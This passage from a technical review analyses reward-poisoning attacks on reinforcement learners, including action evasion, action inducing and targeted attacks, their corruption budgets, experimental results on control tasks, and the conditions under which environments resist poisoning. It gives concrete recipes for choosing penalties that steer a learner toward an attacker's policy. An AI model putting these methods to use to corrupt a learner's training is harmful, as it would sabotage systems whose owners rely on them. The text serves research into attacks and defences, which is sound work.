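The performance bound also concerns the policy that looks best under the false rewards, so the theorem doesn't rule out a learner reaching a good policy early in training and then abandoning it. The experiments do account for this, because they score the attacker on the best policy the learner reaches at any point in training.

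With continuous actions, the looser bound on altered steps is

(1 − p)δT/m + pT,

where m is the smallest distance in any state between the action of π̂ and the edge of the penalised region. With m = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.02, the bound is 26.5% of all steps, compared with 6.9% for discrete actions with the same δ and p.

The margin m may well be much smaller than 0.2. If the truly best action lies inside the penalised region and the true value falls off smoothly around it, the best remaining action is just outside the region, so m is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. A learner that settles at the region's edge and adds noise to its actions will also cross into the region often, unless the penalties push it further away. For continuous tasks, then, experiments mostly have to determine whether the attack alters few rewards.

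### CartPole, worked through

In the CartPole task, a pole stands on a cart, and at each step the learner pushes the cart left or right. It earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. Suppose that whenever the learner pushes left, the attacker subtracts 5 from the reward, the amount Xu and colleagues use in this task.

A policy that balances the pole has to push left about half the time. Over 500 steps, it earns 500 points but loses 5 for each of about 250 left pushes, for a score of about −750. A policy that always pushes right drops the pole after about ten steps but is never penalized, so it gets a much higher score, about 10, even though it fails the task.

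Compromises don't help the learner either. When it balances, it pushes left about as often as right, so each left push adds roughly two steps. Those steps earn 2 points, but the penalty for the push is 5. The attacker could even use a smaller penalty, since the balancing policy scores below 10 as soon as the penalty exceeds 490/250, or 1.96.

Once the learner always prefers to push right, the attacker has little to do. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 still pushes left on about 5% of steps, so δ = 0.05. Xu and colleagues train for T = 80,000 steps in CartPole. If p = 0.02, the bound on altered steps is

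0.98 × 0.05 × 80,000 + 0.02 × 80,000 = 3,920 + 1,600 = 5,520,

or 6.9% of training. The bound on expected performance is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 500, which is about 20 points out of 500.

The same amounts do much less damage in other arrangements:

| What the attacker does | Score of a balancing policy | Score of always pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 10 |
| Subtracts 5 on a random 6.9% of steps | about 328 | about 7 |
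| Adds 5 for every push right | 1,750 | 60 |
| Adds 5 for every push right and subtracts 5 for every push left | 500 | 60 |
| Subtracts 5 for every push left | −750 | 10 |

In CartPole, the random attacker alters as many rewards as the bound for action evasion allows, but the balancing policy still earns more than the policy that lets the pole fall. Bonuses fail because the learner collects more of them by keeping the pole up. If the bonus is for pushing right, a balancing policy collects it 250 times per episode and the policy that falls collects it only ten times, so balancing earns more however large the bonus is. The first version of the paper reports that Xu and colleagues gave such bonuses to actions chosen by a random policy, and the learner's performance stayed the same at every bonus size they tried.

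Bonuses also have the weakness they had in the two-armed bandit: if they do succeed, the attacker has to pay on nearly every step.

The example uses a reference policy that always pushes left. A random reference policy would push left in some states and right in others. A balancing policy would probably still agree with it about half the time and score about the same. The learner would then look for a policy that always does the opposite of the random one, and such a policy is unlikely to balance a pole.

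In the experiments, the attacker can also change the rewards only up to a total cap per episode, which is 500 in CartPole. He can therefore impose at most 100 penalties of 5, and a policy that balances for all 500 steps scores 500 − 500 = 0. Falling over still scores higher, but by 10 points instead of 760. The cap also makes the reward for pushing left depend on how much the attacker has already changed the rewards in that episode. Strictly speaking, the learner no longer faces a fixed environment, so the theorems don't cover the capped attack.

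### Steering a learner towards a chosen policy

Action inducing already contains most of a targeted attack. The attacker only has to replace the random reference policy with the one he wants. For discrete actions, the adaptive target attack of Xu and Singh does exactly this. The new element is the penalty for continuous actions, which grows in proportion to the distance from the target action:

false reward = true reward − Δ d(a, π†(s)).

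With Δ = 50, the learner's penalty is 5 for an action at distance 0.1 from the target, 25 for one at distance 0.5, and zero for an exact match.

Xu and Singh compare this with a version that, like action inducing, subtracts the full penalty from the reward for every action outside a fixed radius of the target. If the radius is large, the learner can settle on any action inside it, which may be far from the target. If the radius is small, the learner rarely picks an action inside it by chance, and every action outside receives the same penalty, so the learner can't tell which way to move. There may be no radius that avoids both problems. With a proportional penalty, the learner can tell at every step whether it has moved closer.

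*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* calls an attack adaptive if its changes depend on the learner's progress, and non-adaptive if they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. By this definition, the adaptive target attack is non-adaptive. Only the size of its penalty varies, with the distance between two actions.

The attack works only if Δ is large enough to make the target policy optimal in the false environment. If the learner can gain more true reward by moving away from the target than it loses in penalties, it will settle on a different policy. When Δ is large enough and the learner can handle the false environment, the earlier bound applies, and the attacker's changes total at most (δ + p)TΔ.

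This bound limits the total size of the changes, not the number of altered steps. With discrete actions, each alteration has size Δ, so dividing the bound by Δ gives a count of at most (δ + p)T altered steps. With continuous actions, the learner almost never matches the target exactly, so the attacker alters nearly every reward, usually by a small amount. The bound therefore supports the claim that the changes are small on average, but not the claim that an attacker needs to alter only a few rewards.

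Whether these changes are small depends on the task. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Xu and Singh train for 600,000 steps and use Δ = 50 in some experiments. With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.02, the bound allows a total change of 2.1 million, or 3.5 per step. That is more than a quarter of the range of average reward per step, which Xu and colleagues put at 12 in an earlier paper, so an owner who monitored average rewards might notice it.

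Xu and Singh also show that their adaptive target attack is the best of its kind, in a limited sense. They consider all false environments in which the target policy is optimal, the learner can learn as assumed, and the change to an action's reward is at most Δ times its distance from the target. Among these, the attack gives the target policy the largest advantage over every other policy, because it lowers the reward of every other action as much as the limit allows and leaves the target action's reward unchanged. But the limit is proportional to distance from the target, just as the attack's changes are, so the result doesn't rule out a better attack of a different form.

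Xu and Singh's baseline for discrete actions, the greedy target attack, adds bonuses for the target action as well as penalties for other actions. It alters every reward, for a total of ΔT, which is about 14 times the bound for the adaptive target attack when δ + p = 0.07. It can also fail, as the CartPole table shows. The attacker there wants the learner to push right all the time, but the balancing policy's bonuses and penalties cancel out, so it still scores 500, against 60 for always pushing right.

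The greedy attack also does worse than the adaptive target attack once the attacker's budget runs out. The learner then receives true rewards for the target action, the one it takes most often, and quickly corrects its inflated estimate of that action's value. The adaptive target attack leaves the target action's rewards unchanged, so the learner's errors are in its estimates for the other actions, and it corrects them only when it tries those actions. Because the learner seldom explores, the attack needs only a small budget and its damage lasts for a while after it ends.

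The attacker needs a target policy, and a useful one may be hard to get. Xu and Singh trained their own skilled target policies in the environment. The penalty rule requires no knowledge of the environment's dynamics, but an attacker who wants a policy that performs well and misbehaves only in some situations would probably need to train it there or in a good copy. A random target policy, or one that takes the same action in every state, needs no training.

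*Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) is a revised journal version of this work. It keeps the adaptive target attack but makes broader claims for it. The 2023 version emphasised that the attack was optimal under stated conditions. In the revision, Xu and Singh call the attack "universal", meaning that it works efficiently against any efficient learner in general environments. They present it as the attack in their framework that needs the smallest per-step change, and prove a lower bound on its efficiency. The old and new claims are closely related, because if the attack gives the target policy the largest advantage for any given Δ, it should also be the first to make that policy optimal as Δ increases. The claim of universality assumes an efficient learner, so it doesn't extend to one that explores much more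 than it needs to.

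## Do experiments support the argument?

In simulated control tasks, false rewards on 1% or 2% of training steps can make an otherwise successful learner fail. The evidence that efficient exploration causes this is weaker, because most experiments compare attacks and few vary how much the learner explores.

### How Xu and colleagues tested their attacks

Xu and colleagues used eight standard tasks. Four have discrete actions: CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The other four (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer) have continuous actions, and the learner has to move a simulated robot forwards.

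The experiments on discrete tasks tested attacks on two variants of deep Q-learning, duelling DQN and double duelling DQN. Duelling DQN estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action in it. Double duelling DQN also corrects for Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The experiments on robot tasks tested attacks on DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO.

Training lasted 80,000 steps in three of the discrete tasks, 120,000 in LunarLander and 600,000 in the robot tasks, which was long enough for an unattacked learner to converge. Xu and colleagues ran each setting ten times and averaged the scores of the best policy found at any point in each run. The attacker's reference policy always came from a different algorithm than the learner's, so similarity between the two couldn't help the attack.

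They counted an attack as a success if this average fell below both the unattacked score and the score under the uniform random attack. Even a small drop would count, so the scores are more informative than the number of successes.

In two tasks, the settings also break Xu and colleagues' own rule that the changes in an episode stay within the gap between the best and the worst policy. The cap is 200 and the gap 100 in MountainCar, and the cap is 500 and the gap 400 in Acrobot. This may not have mattered much, because they varied the cap in both tasks and found little effect unless the cap was very small.

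### The Hopper results

The most detailed figures are for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Without an attack, the best policy scored 3,502 on average with TD3 and 3,496 with SAC. The table gives the average best score at four corruption rates, which correspond to 600, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 altered rewards. The figures in brackets measure the spread across the ten runs.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
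|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, uniform random | 3,580 (147) | 3,524 (212) | 3,482 (215) | 3,021 (1,032) |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 (133) | 2,845 (895) | 159 (286) | 23 (49) |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 (87) | 3,072 (860) | 963 (206) | 1,501 (690) |
| SAC, uniform random | 3,468 (106) | 3,414 (114) | 3,355 (296) | 3,492 (90) |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 (125) | 3,335 (165) | 2,220 (1,134) | 55 (113) |
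| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 (107) | 3,489 (81) | 2,224 (1,118) | 2,901 (628) |

At a corruption rate of 2%, action evasion left TD3 with less than 1% of its normal score and SAC with less than 2%. These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so the learners hardly ever found a policy that could hop, even briefly. The uniform random attack altered the same share of rewards and did little harm, so the damage depends on which rewards are altered. Choosing them can be very simple, since the attacker used a random reference policy and knew nothing about how the robot moves.

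At 0.1%, neither attack had a clear effect. The 600 alterations allowed can run out while the learner is still acting almost at random, and it then has the rest of training to recover on unaltered rewards.

Xu and colleagues label the figures in brackets as variances, but they make more sense as standard deviations. A variance of 1,134 would mean that the SAC runs typically scored within about 34 points of their average of 2,220. That would be odd for a learner that scores over 3,300 when the attack fails and under 100 when it works. If the figures are standard deviations, the middling averages probably combine runs where the attack worked with runs where it failed. For example, nine runs at about 3,350 and one near zero would give almost exactly the average and spread reported for the uniform random attack on TD3 at 2%.

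The exact numbers are uncertain because each setting had only ten runs. Against both learners, action inducing did less damage with a 2% budget than with a 1% budget, which is strange because the attacker follows the same rule until the smaller budget runs out. Chance is the most likely explanation. The difference is a little over two standard errors for TD3 and less than two for SAC.

### Failures and stronger attackers

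The attacks didn't always work. In the first version of the paper, action evasion with a random reference policy failed on LunarLander against double duelling DQN. Action inducing failed on Swimmer against PPO and on Acrobot against double duelling DQN. In the published version, an attack failed on LunarLander against duelling DQN.

The attacker in LunarLander was also the weakest relative to the task. The attacker could change a reward by up to 4 points, about 3.3 times the range of the average reward per step, compared with about 6 times in Hopper. This may partly explain the failures, though the ratio in HalfCheetah was only slightly higher, at 3.5.

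Attackers who knew the environment did better, as expected. In the first version, Xu and colleagues gave the action evasion attack a skilled reference policy, trained by the attacker in the same environment for as many steps as the learner. The attack reduced duelling DQN's score to −200 in MountainCar at a corruption rate of 4%, and double duelling DQN's to −500 in Acrobot at 2%. These are the lowest possible scores in the two tasks, so the learner never found a policy better than random. An attacker who can do this much training in the environment is not the black-box attacker assumed in the main argument.

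All these scores come from older algorithms. DDPG dates from 2015 and SAC from 2018. None of the eight tasks requires the learner to interpret images. The same small group of researchers ran most of the experiments, including those comparing their attacks with other people's. The later black-box attack by Li, Zhang and Wu alters the environment's transitions as well as the rewards, so it is not a replication.

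### Rival ways to spend the budget

The main rival is VA2C-P, an attack designed for policy-based learners and introduced in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020). Such a learner collects a batch of experience with its current policy, updates the policy, and repeats. The attacker intercepts each batch before the update, uses an imitation of the learner's policy to predict how the learner would respond to possible changes, and picks the changes that are likely to do the most harm.

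The attacker in VA2C-P knows the learner's update rule but may have to guess the learner's parameters. A budget limits how many batches the attacker can alter and how much it can change each one.

Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with the version of VA2C-P that has to guess the parameters. They used Sun and colleagues' code and constraints, and trained PPO on Swimmer for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps. Without an attack, the learner averaged a reward of 30.07 per episode over training. VA2C-P reduced this to 25.49. Action evasion reduced it to 14.75 with a random reference policy and to −2.16 with an expert one. Action evasion took 136 seconds of computing time, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P.

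So a simple rule that ignores the learner's algorithm beat an elaborate one that models it, as one would expect if the attacker only needs to predict where the learner will settle. But the comparison covers only one task, and PPO learned less well in Sun and colleagues' code than in Xu and colleagues' code. The constraints also cap the average size of the changes within a batch instead of the number of altered rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that action evasion needs to alter fewer rewards.

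Xu and Singh repeated the comparison for their targeted attack, with a target policy that takes the same action in every state. Their attack was about as effective as the other one and again ran about 50 times faster.

Reversing the sign of rewards is a more obvious attack than action evasion. Xu and colleagues tested it at a corruption rate of 1%, with no limit on the size of the changes. In Hopper, TD3 still scored 3,157 and SAC 3,521, whereas action evasion at the same rate cut TD3's score to 159. A reversal attacker alters every reward from the start, so it reaches the 1% limit after the first 6,000 of 600,000 steps, and the learner trains on uncorrupted rewards from then on.

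In HalfCheetah, sign reversal reduced DDPG's score from 9,341 to 7,463 and TD3's from 9,610 to 7,603. The uniform random attack did about as much damage, leaving DDPG at 6,622 and TD3 at 7,694. This does not fit the theory, which predicts that random alterations fail when all episodes are equally long, as they are in HalfCheetah. The random attack probably did damage because large random errors make learning slower or less stable. Some of the damage in this task may therefore come from corruption in general rather than from where the attacker puts it.

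### Steering the learner to a chosen policy

In the targeted experiments, an attack succeeds if the learner's actions stay close to the target policy's throughout training. The 2023 version of Xu and Singh's paper gives average distances, on the scale from 0 to 1, for random, expert and medium target policies, where the medium policy's performance lies between the other two. Each cell gives the distance without an attack, then the distance under the adaptive target attack.

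| Task and learner | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack moved the learner towards the target in all twelve cases. Random targets were the easiest to teach, perhaps because an untrained network's actions vary little from state to state.

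In the two tasks with discrete actions, the attacker alters the reward on exactly the steps where the learner departs from the target, so the distance under attack is also the corruption rate. The attacker altered between 2% and 9% of rewards in Acrobot. In CartPole, the attacker altered 11% for the random target and about 24% for the other two. The attack on those two targets succeeded only in part, because the learner still departed from the target on about a quarter of its steps, and a quarter of all rewards is not a small share to corrupt.

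With the medium target in Walker2d, the attack changed rewards by an average of 9.9 points per step, about twice the range of the average reward per step.

Xu and Singh also varied the penalty and found that the learner stayed close to the target when the penalty was above a threshold. When the penalty was very small, the learner ended up almost as far from the target as it did without an attack, presumably because the target was no longer the best policy under the false rewards.

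In a further test, the attacker had a fixed total budget. The largest budget in MountainCar averaged 0.3 per step over 240,000 steps, enough to apply a penalty of 3 on 10% of them. The learner's distance from the target dropped quickly and stayed low for a long time. It rose slowly late in training but remained below the unattacked level. Under the greedy target attack, which alters every reward, the distance rose again much sooner.

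The 2025 revision by Xu and Singh also finds that the attack leads current learners to various target policies on limited budgets. The figures above come from the 2023 experiments.

### Is exploration the reason?

From a low score under attack, we can conclude only that false rewards misled the learner. To test whether efficient exploration let the attacker succeed by corrupting few rewards, we also need to know how often the learner tried the penalised actions, and whether the attacker would have had to corrupt more rewards to mislead a learner that explored more.

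The theory predicts that the attacker will need to intervene less as training goes on. In MountainCar, Xu and colleagues found that the learner took penalised actions less often as training progressed. Xu and Singh's training logs have the same pattern in MountainCar and HalfCheetah, where the learner's actions moved steadily closer to the target's under the adaptive target attack.

This is good evidence about how many rewards the attacker has to alter. The learner itself reduces that number by avoiding the actions he penalises. But any learner that eventually sticks to whatever looks best would produce similar results, even one that explores as badly as the purely greedy bandit learner. So the results support the broader claim that attacks on such learners require few altered rewards, whether or not the learners are efficient.

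Comparisons between algorithms offer some weaker hints. In Hopper, action evasion at a 1% corruption rate made TD3 fail but left SAC with an average of 2,220, and SAC did not fail until the rate reached 2%. SAC's entropy bonus rewards it for varying its actions, so needing more corruption to mislead it fits the argument. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways that might explain the gap just as well.

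The first version of Xu and colleagues' paper makes a similar comparison of the two Q-learning variants. In Acrobot and MountainCar, penalties for departing from a random policy worked better against duelling DQN, while bonuses for following it worked better against double duelling DQN. They suggest that double duelling DQN probably explores poor actions more. In theory this would favour bonuses, because an attacker who adds bonuses alters fewer rewards when the learner often strays from the promoted policy. This guess is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

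In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) varied a learner's probability of exploring and the aggressiveness of the attack on its rewards. The learner moved through a small grid and received a reward only for reaching the goal. The false rewards could mislead the learner, but its policy was more robust when it explored less.

This seems to contradict the argument. If efficient explorers are easy to attack because they rarely return to a penalised action, extra exploration should protect a learner. The finding and the argument may both hold, because exploring exposes a learner to false rewards as well as true ones. If the false rewards lie off the path a learner already follows, a learner that rarely leaves that path will rarely encounter them. In the attacks of Xu and colleagues, however, the penalties begin with training and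 can fall on the good actions themselves, so a learner cannot avoid them by keeping to the good path.

The two results also concern different quantities, since Majadas and colleagues' finding is about how good the learned policy is under an attack, while the efficiency argument is about how many rewards an attacker must alter to succeed. A small grid with a single rewarded goal is very different from Hopper, so their result doesn't refute the argument, but it does count against the simple rule that more exploration makes a learner safer.

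A second finding from Majadas and colleagues fits the argument better. Attacking in every episode required the least tampering overall, a result they call counterintuitive. The explanation may be the same as in the two-armed bandit, where the attacker altered fewer payoffs in total when he falsified a larger share of arm A's.

### Learners that don't explore at all

Offline reinforcement learning comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the learner does no exploring that an attacker could exploit. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh attacked offline learners and included two of the online attacks for comparison.

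In their own method, the policy contrast attack, the attacker first reverses every reward in the data and trains a bad policy on the result. He then trains five good policies. Finally, he raises the rewards of recorded actions close to the bad policy's and sets the rewards of those close to the good policies' to a low value. He needs the whole dataset and enough computing power to train several policies, far more than the online attacker has.

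Every attacker had a budget equal to the total change needed to reverse a random 30% of the rewards. The table gives final scores, where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert. "Medium" data come from a policy of middling skill, "medium-expert" data add an expert's behaviour, and "replay" data come from the training history of a medium policy. TD3+BC, IQL and CQL are offline learning algorithms.

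| Data and learner | No attack | Random 30% reversed | Action inducing | Policy contrast | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| HalfCheetah, replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
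| Walker2d, replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 37.5 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Reversing all the rewards ruined most of these learners, so false rewards can mislead a learner that doesn't explore. But attacks needed a large budget to do much harm. The policy contrast attack lowered the average score across the six cases from 81.4 to 55.2, a loss of about a third. In online learning, by contrast, the action evasion attack cut TD3's score in Hopper by over 95% at a corruption rate of 1%.

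The difference remains when we compare the total size of the changes. Reversing a reward changes it by twice its value, so reversing 30% of the rewards produces changes equal to about 60% of the total absolute size of all rewards. In the online Hopper experiment at 1% corruption, the changes came to at most 0.25 per step, or about 7% of the roughly 3.5 per step that a good policy earns.

Xu, Gumaste and Singh argue that offline attacks are harder because the learner's data always contains the recorded good behaviour, whatever the attacker does to the rewards. An online attacker can mislead the learner into collecting data only on poor states and actions, so that it never observes how a good policy would work. This is the most direct support for the view that online attacks need to corrupt few rewards because the learner controls its own data.

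However, the comparison has a serious flaw. Offline learners are usually pessimistic, meaning that they avoid behaviour the data don't cover. If the data contain only decent behaviour, such a learner will behave decently even with useless rewards. This, rather than the absence of exploration, is why the Walker2d learner trained on medium data kept 67.7 of its 81.8 points when every reward had the wrong sign.

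The replay data partly avoid this problem because they contain bad behaviour as well as good, and reversing all the rewards brought the scores of all three learners trained on them close to zero. The policy contrast attack cut the combined score on these three datasets by about half, a larger loss than on the full set. Even so, the attacker did less damage than the online one, despite having a much bigger budget. The online figures are also the best scores at any time in training, while the offline ones are final scores, which makes the online attacker's test harder.

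A cleaner test would keep the algorithm and the task fixed and change only the exploration rate. In MountainCar, which has three actions, an epsilon-greedy learner that has settled on the target policy takes another action on 2ε/3 of its steps. Action inducing should therefore require false rewards on about 7% of steps at ε = 0.1 and on 33% at ε = 0.5. If exploration affects only how many rewards the attacker must alter, an attacker with no limit on alterations should mislead both learners equally well, and one who can alter 10% of the rewards should succeed far more often against the learner with ε = 0.1.

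## When can rewards not be poisoned cheaply?

Some attacks fail even against a learner that was not designed to resist them. The attacker's changes may be too small to alter which of two actions looks better, or he may be unable to make one action look worse without also changing the rewards of the action he wants to promote. These limits come largely from the task, so misleading the same efficient learner can take little corruption in one environment and much more in another.

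### Changes too small to matter

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* gives the simplest limit on reward poisoning. The learner uses Q-learning with a table of estimates and epsilon-greedy exploration. The attacker sees the table and can alter every reward, each by at most B.

The attacker distorts an estimate most by shifting every reward by B in the same direction. With a discount factor γ, these shifts add up to B + γB + γ²B + …, or B/(1 − γ), so every estimate ends up within B/(1 − γ) of its true value. The attacker can raise one action's estimate and lower another's by at most this amount, so he can't reverse their order if their true values differ by more than 2B/(1 − γ). If the best action leads the runner-up by more than that in every state, the learner eventually finds the policy that is optimal under the true rewards.

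A second threshold applies to a particular target policy. It depends on G, the largest amount, across all states, by which the target's action falls short of the best one. If B is below (1 − γ)G/2, the attacker can't keep the learner on the target policy, though he may still keep it away from the optimal policy. If B is above (1 + γ)G/2, he can force the learner to follow the target.

The paper's example is a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk left into the wall when it is in the leftmost state. With γ = 0.9, the attack is sure to fail if B is below 0.0069 and can succeed if B is above 0.132. The theory doesn't determine the outcome between these values, but in experiments attacks worked at 0.1.

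The guaranteed protection is therefore weak, since 0.0069 is about 7% of the penalty for one move. It gets weaker as the learner looks further ahead. At γ = 0.99, the same shortfall G would give a threshold one tenth as high. The paper suggests that an owner could design rewards with larger gaps between good and bad actions, but multiplying every reward by ten helps only if the attacker's cap doesn't grow too.

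Below the lower threshold, the attacker fails however many rewards he alters. He succeeds above the upper one, but may have to alter many rewards to do so. The attack used for that result raises the estimates of target actions as well as lowering the others, so he must keep altering rewards after the learner has settled. The paper measures the attack by the number of steps on which the learner's table disagrees with the target, which reflects how quickly the attack works, not how many rewards he alters.

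By this measure, adaptive attackers, who follow the learner's progress, can do much better than non-adaptive ones. A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the learner to reach his target states by chance, and with epsilon-greedy exploration that wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker watches the learner's table and uses temporary rewards to lead the learner to the target state furthest from the start. He teaches the action he wants there, then moves on to the next target state without undoing his earlier work. If he has only a few target states, the time he needs grows polynomially in environments such as grids.

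On the five-state chain, the learner disagreed with the target on 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack and on about 30 under the adaptive one. But the adaptive attacker had a cap of 1 and the non-adaptive attacker a cap of 0.2. When both had a cap of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no faster. A fairer comparison gave every attacker a cap of 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states. The number of steps on which the learner disagreed with the target grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain under the best non-adaptive attack, but only in proportion to the length under the adaptive attacks.

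The non-adaptive attacker needs so much time because the learner explores inefficiently. Better exploration would help the attacker here too, because a learner that sought out unfamiliar states would reach the false rewards and settle on the attacker's policy sooner.

### Attackers who start out ignorant

An attacker needs to know the environment to design these attacks. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* quantifies what it takes to learn about the environment first. It considers a series of no-regret learners that train one after another in the same environment, as personal assistants for different users might.

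A fully informed attacker leaves the target action's reward alone. From the reward of any other action a in state s, he subtracts

Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ε/μ,

or nothing if this is negative. Q†(s, a) is the value of taking a once and following the target policy afterwards, and V†(s) is the value of following the target throughout. The first two terms cancel whatever the learner would gain by departing from the target. The last term adds a safety margin ε, divided by the frequency μ with which a policy that departs only in s visits that state. No smaller penalty makes the target best by the required margin.

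An attacker who knows none of these quantities uses the first few learners only to estimate them. He replaces all their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip regardless of the action. Every action is then equally good, but a learner must still try them all to meet its performance guarantee, because any action it neglected might be slightly better. These trials give the attacker the data he needs. Against the remaining learners, he uses a penalty large enough to work in every environment that fits the data.

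The number of sacrificed learners grows only with the logarithm of the total number, so over a long series of learners the average corruption per learner approaches what an informed attacker needs. The method is useless against a single learner, because the attacker would corrupt practically every reward just to gather information. The number of sacrificed learners also rises steeply as the rarest state becomes rarer. The result is purely theoretical, and its proof requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability, a condition that many mazes and robot tasks don't satisfy.

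The penalty formula gives a finite number for every action, so an attacker who can change each reward separately and by any amount can force any target policy in such an environment. An attack can fail only if the attacker can't change rewards separately or is limited in how much he can change them.

### Rewards with a fixed range

An attacker can't impose an arbitrarily large penalty if rewards must stay within a fixed range, as with clicks worth 0 or 1 and ratings from one to five stars. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who may alter a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, they proved that if true and false rewards must both lie between 0 and 1, this attacker can't make the learner follow certain target policies.

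A two-step episode illustrates the problem. The learner first goes left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a poor room with probability 0.9 and a rich room with probability 0.1. Going right gives a reward of 0.5 and always leads to the rich room. The poor room gives a reward of 0.1 and the rich room gives 1. The expected total reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.29 for going left and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for going right.

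Suppose the attacker wants the learner to go left. He can cut the reward for going right to 0, but going right is still worth 1 because of the rich room. Without the lower limit, he could report a reward of −1 for going right, which would bring its total value to 0, and the learner would go left.

If the attacker could alter rewards on the target's own path, he could falsify the rich room's reward instead. The learner enters that room in a tenth of episodes even when it always goes left, so he would have to keep doing this for as long as training lasts. The number of altered rewards would grow in proportion to training, which theorists count as expensive. Yet one altered reward in every ten two-step episodes is only 5% of steps, well within the range that Xu and colleagues tested. An attack may therefore still be practical even if theory proves that the share of rewards it must alter can't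 shrink toward zero.

Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker can overcome the fixed range if he can alter actions as well as rewards. Whenever the learner chooses an action other than the target's, he substitutes the target's action and reports a reward of 0. The learner therefore never reaches the rich room by going right, and it sees a reward of 0 each time it tries. This works against any learner whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, and the amount of corruption he needs grows at the same rate. If rewards have no fixed range, he can achieve the same rate by altering rewards alone.

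### Actions that share features

A tabular learner keeps a separate estimate for each action, so false rewards for one action don't change its direct evidence about the others. Many other learners generalise from one action to another. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when this generalisation can protect a learner in a linear MDP.

In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each state-action pair. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights for every pair at a given step of the episode. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features, so the value of an action in a state is a weighted sum of that pair's features too. A tabular environment is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

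The test for whether an attacker can force a target policy π† is an optimisation problem. Let φ(s, a) be the features of action a in state s, θₕ the true reward weights at step h, and θ†ₕ the false weights. The attacker chooses the false weights that give the largest margin ε, subject to three conditions:

- **Target actions win:** in every state the target policy reaches, Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a, where Q† is the value under the false weights.
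- **The target's own path stays honest:** in those states, φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ.
- **The weights stay moderate:** the length of θ†ₕ, as a vector, is at most √d.

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably when the numbers of states and actions are manageable. If the largest margin ε* is positive, an attacker can force the target on any no-regret learner with total corruption that grows more slowly than the length of training. The reasoning is the same as in the bandit, with ε* in place of the gap between the two arms. If ε* is zero or negative, the environment is intrinsically robust against that target.

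Suppose one state has two actions and a single feature, which is 0.5 for action A and 1 for action B. The true weight is 0.8, so the reward is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. The attacker wants the learner to choose A. Leaving A's reward at 0.4 fixes the weight at 0.8 and therefore B's reward at 0.8, so ε* = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. To make B look worse than A, the attacker would need a negative weight, which would make A's reward appear negative too.

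The attacker might attack anyway, by reporting −1 whenever the learner picks B. Suppose the learner fits the weight by least squares and picks the action with the higher predicted reward. Each honest reward from A pushes the weight up, which, unlike in an ordinary bandit, also raises the prediction for B, so the learner soon tries B again. The false rewards outweigh the honest ones only if the learner picks B at least once for every five times it picks A. The attacker therefore has to alter about a sixth of all rewards for as long as training lasts.

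If the attacker tells a bigger lie and reports −10 for B, the learner needs to pick B only once for every 50 times it picks A, so he alters just under 2% of rewards. The total size of his changes still grows in proportion to the length of training, at about 0.21 per step, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measure an attack by this total. If nothing limits the size of each change, an attacker can therefore keep the learner on his chosen action for 98% of steps even in an environment that is intrinsically robust by their definition.

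The protection disappears if B has a feature that A lacks. Let A's features be (0.5, 0) and B's (0.8, 0.6), with true weights of 0.8 and about 0.27. The true rewards are still 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and only the features differ from the previous example. The attacker can now lower the second weight to −1 and leave the first unchanged. B's reward then appears to be 0.64 − 0.6 = 0.04, while A's stays at 0.4.

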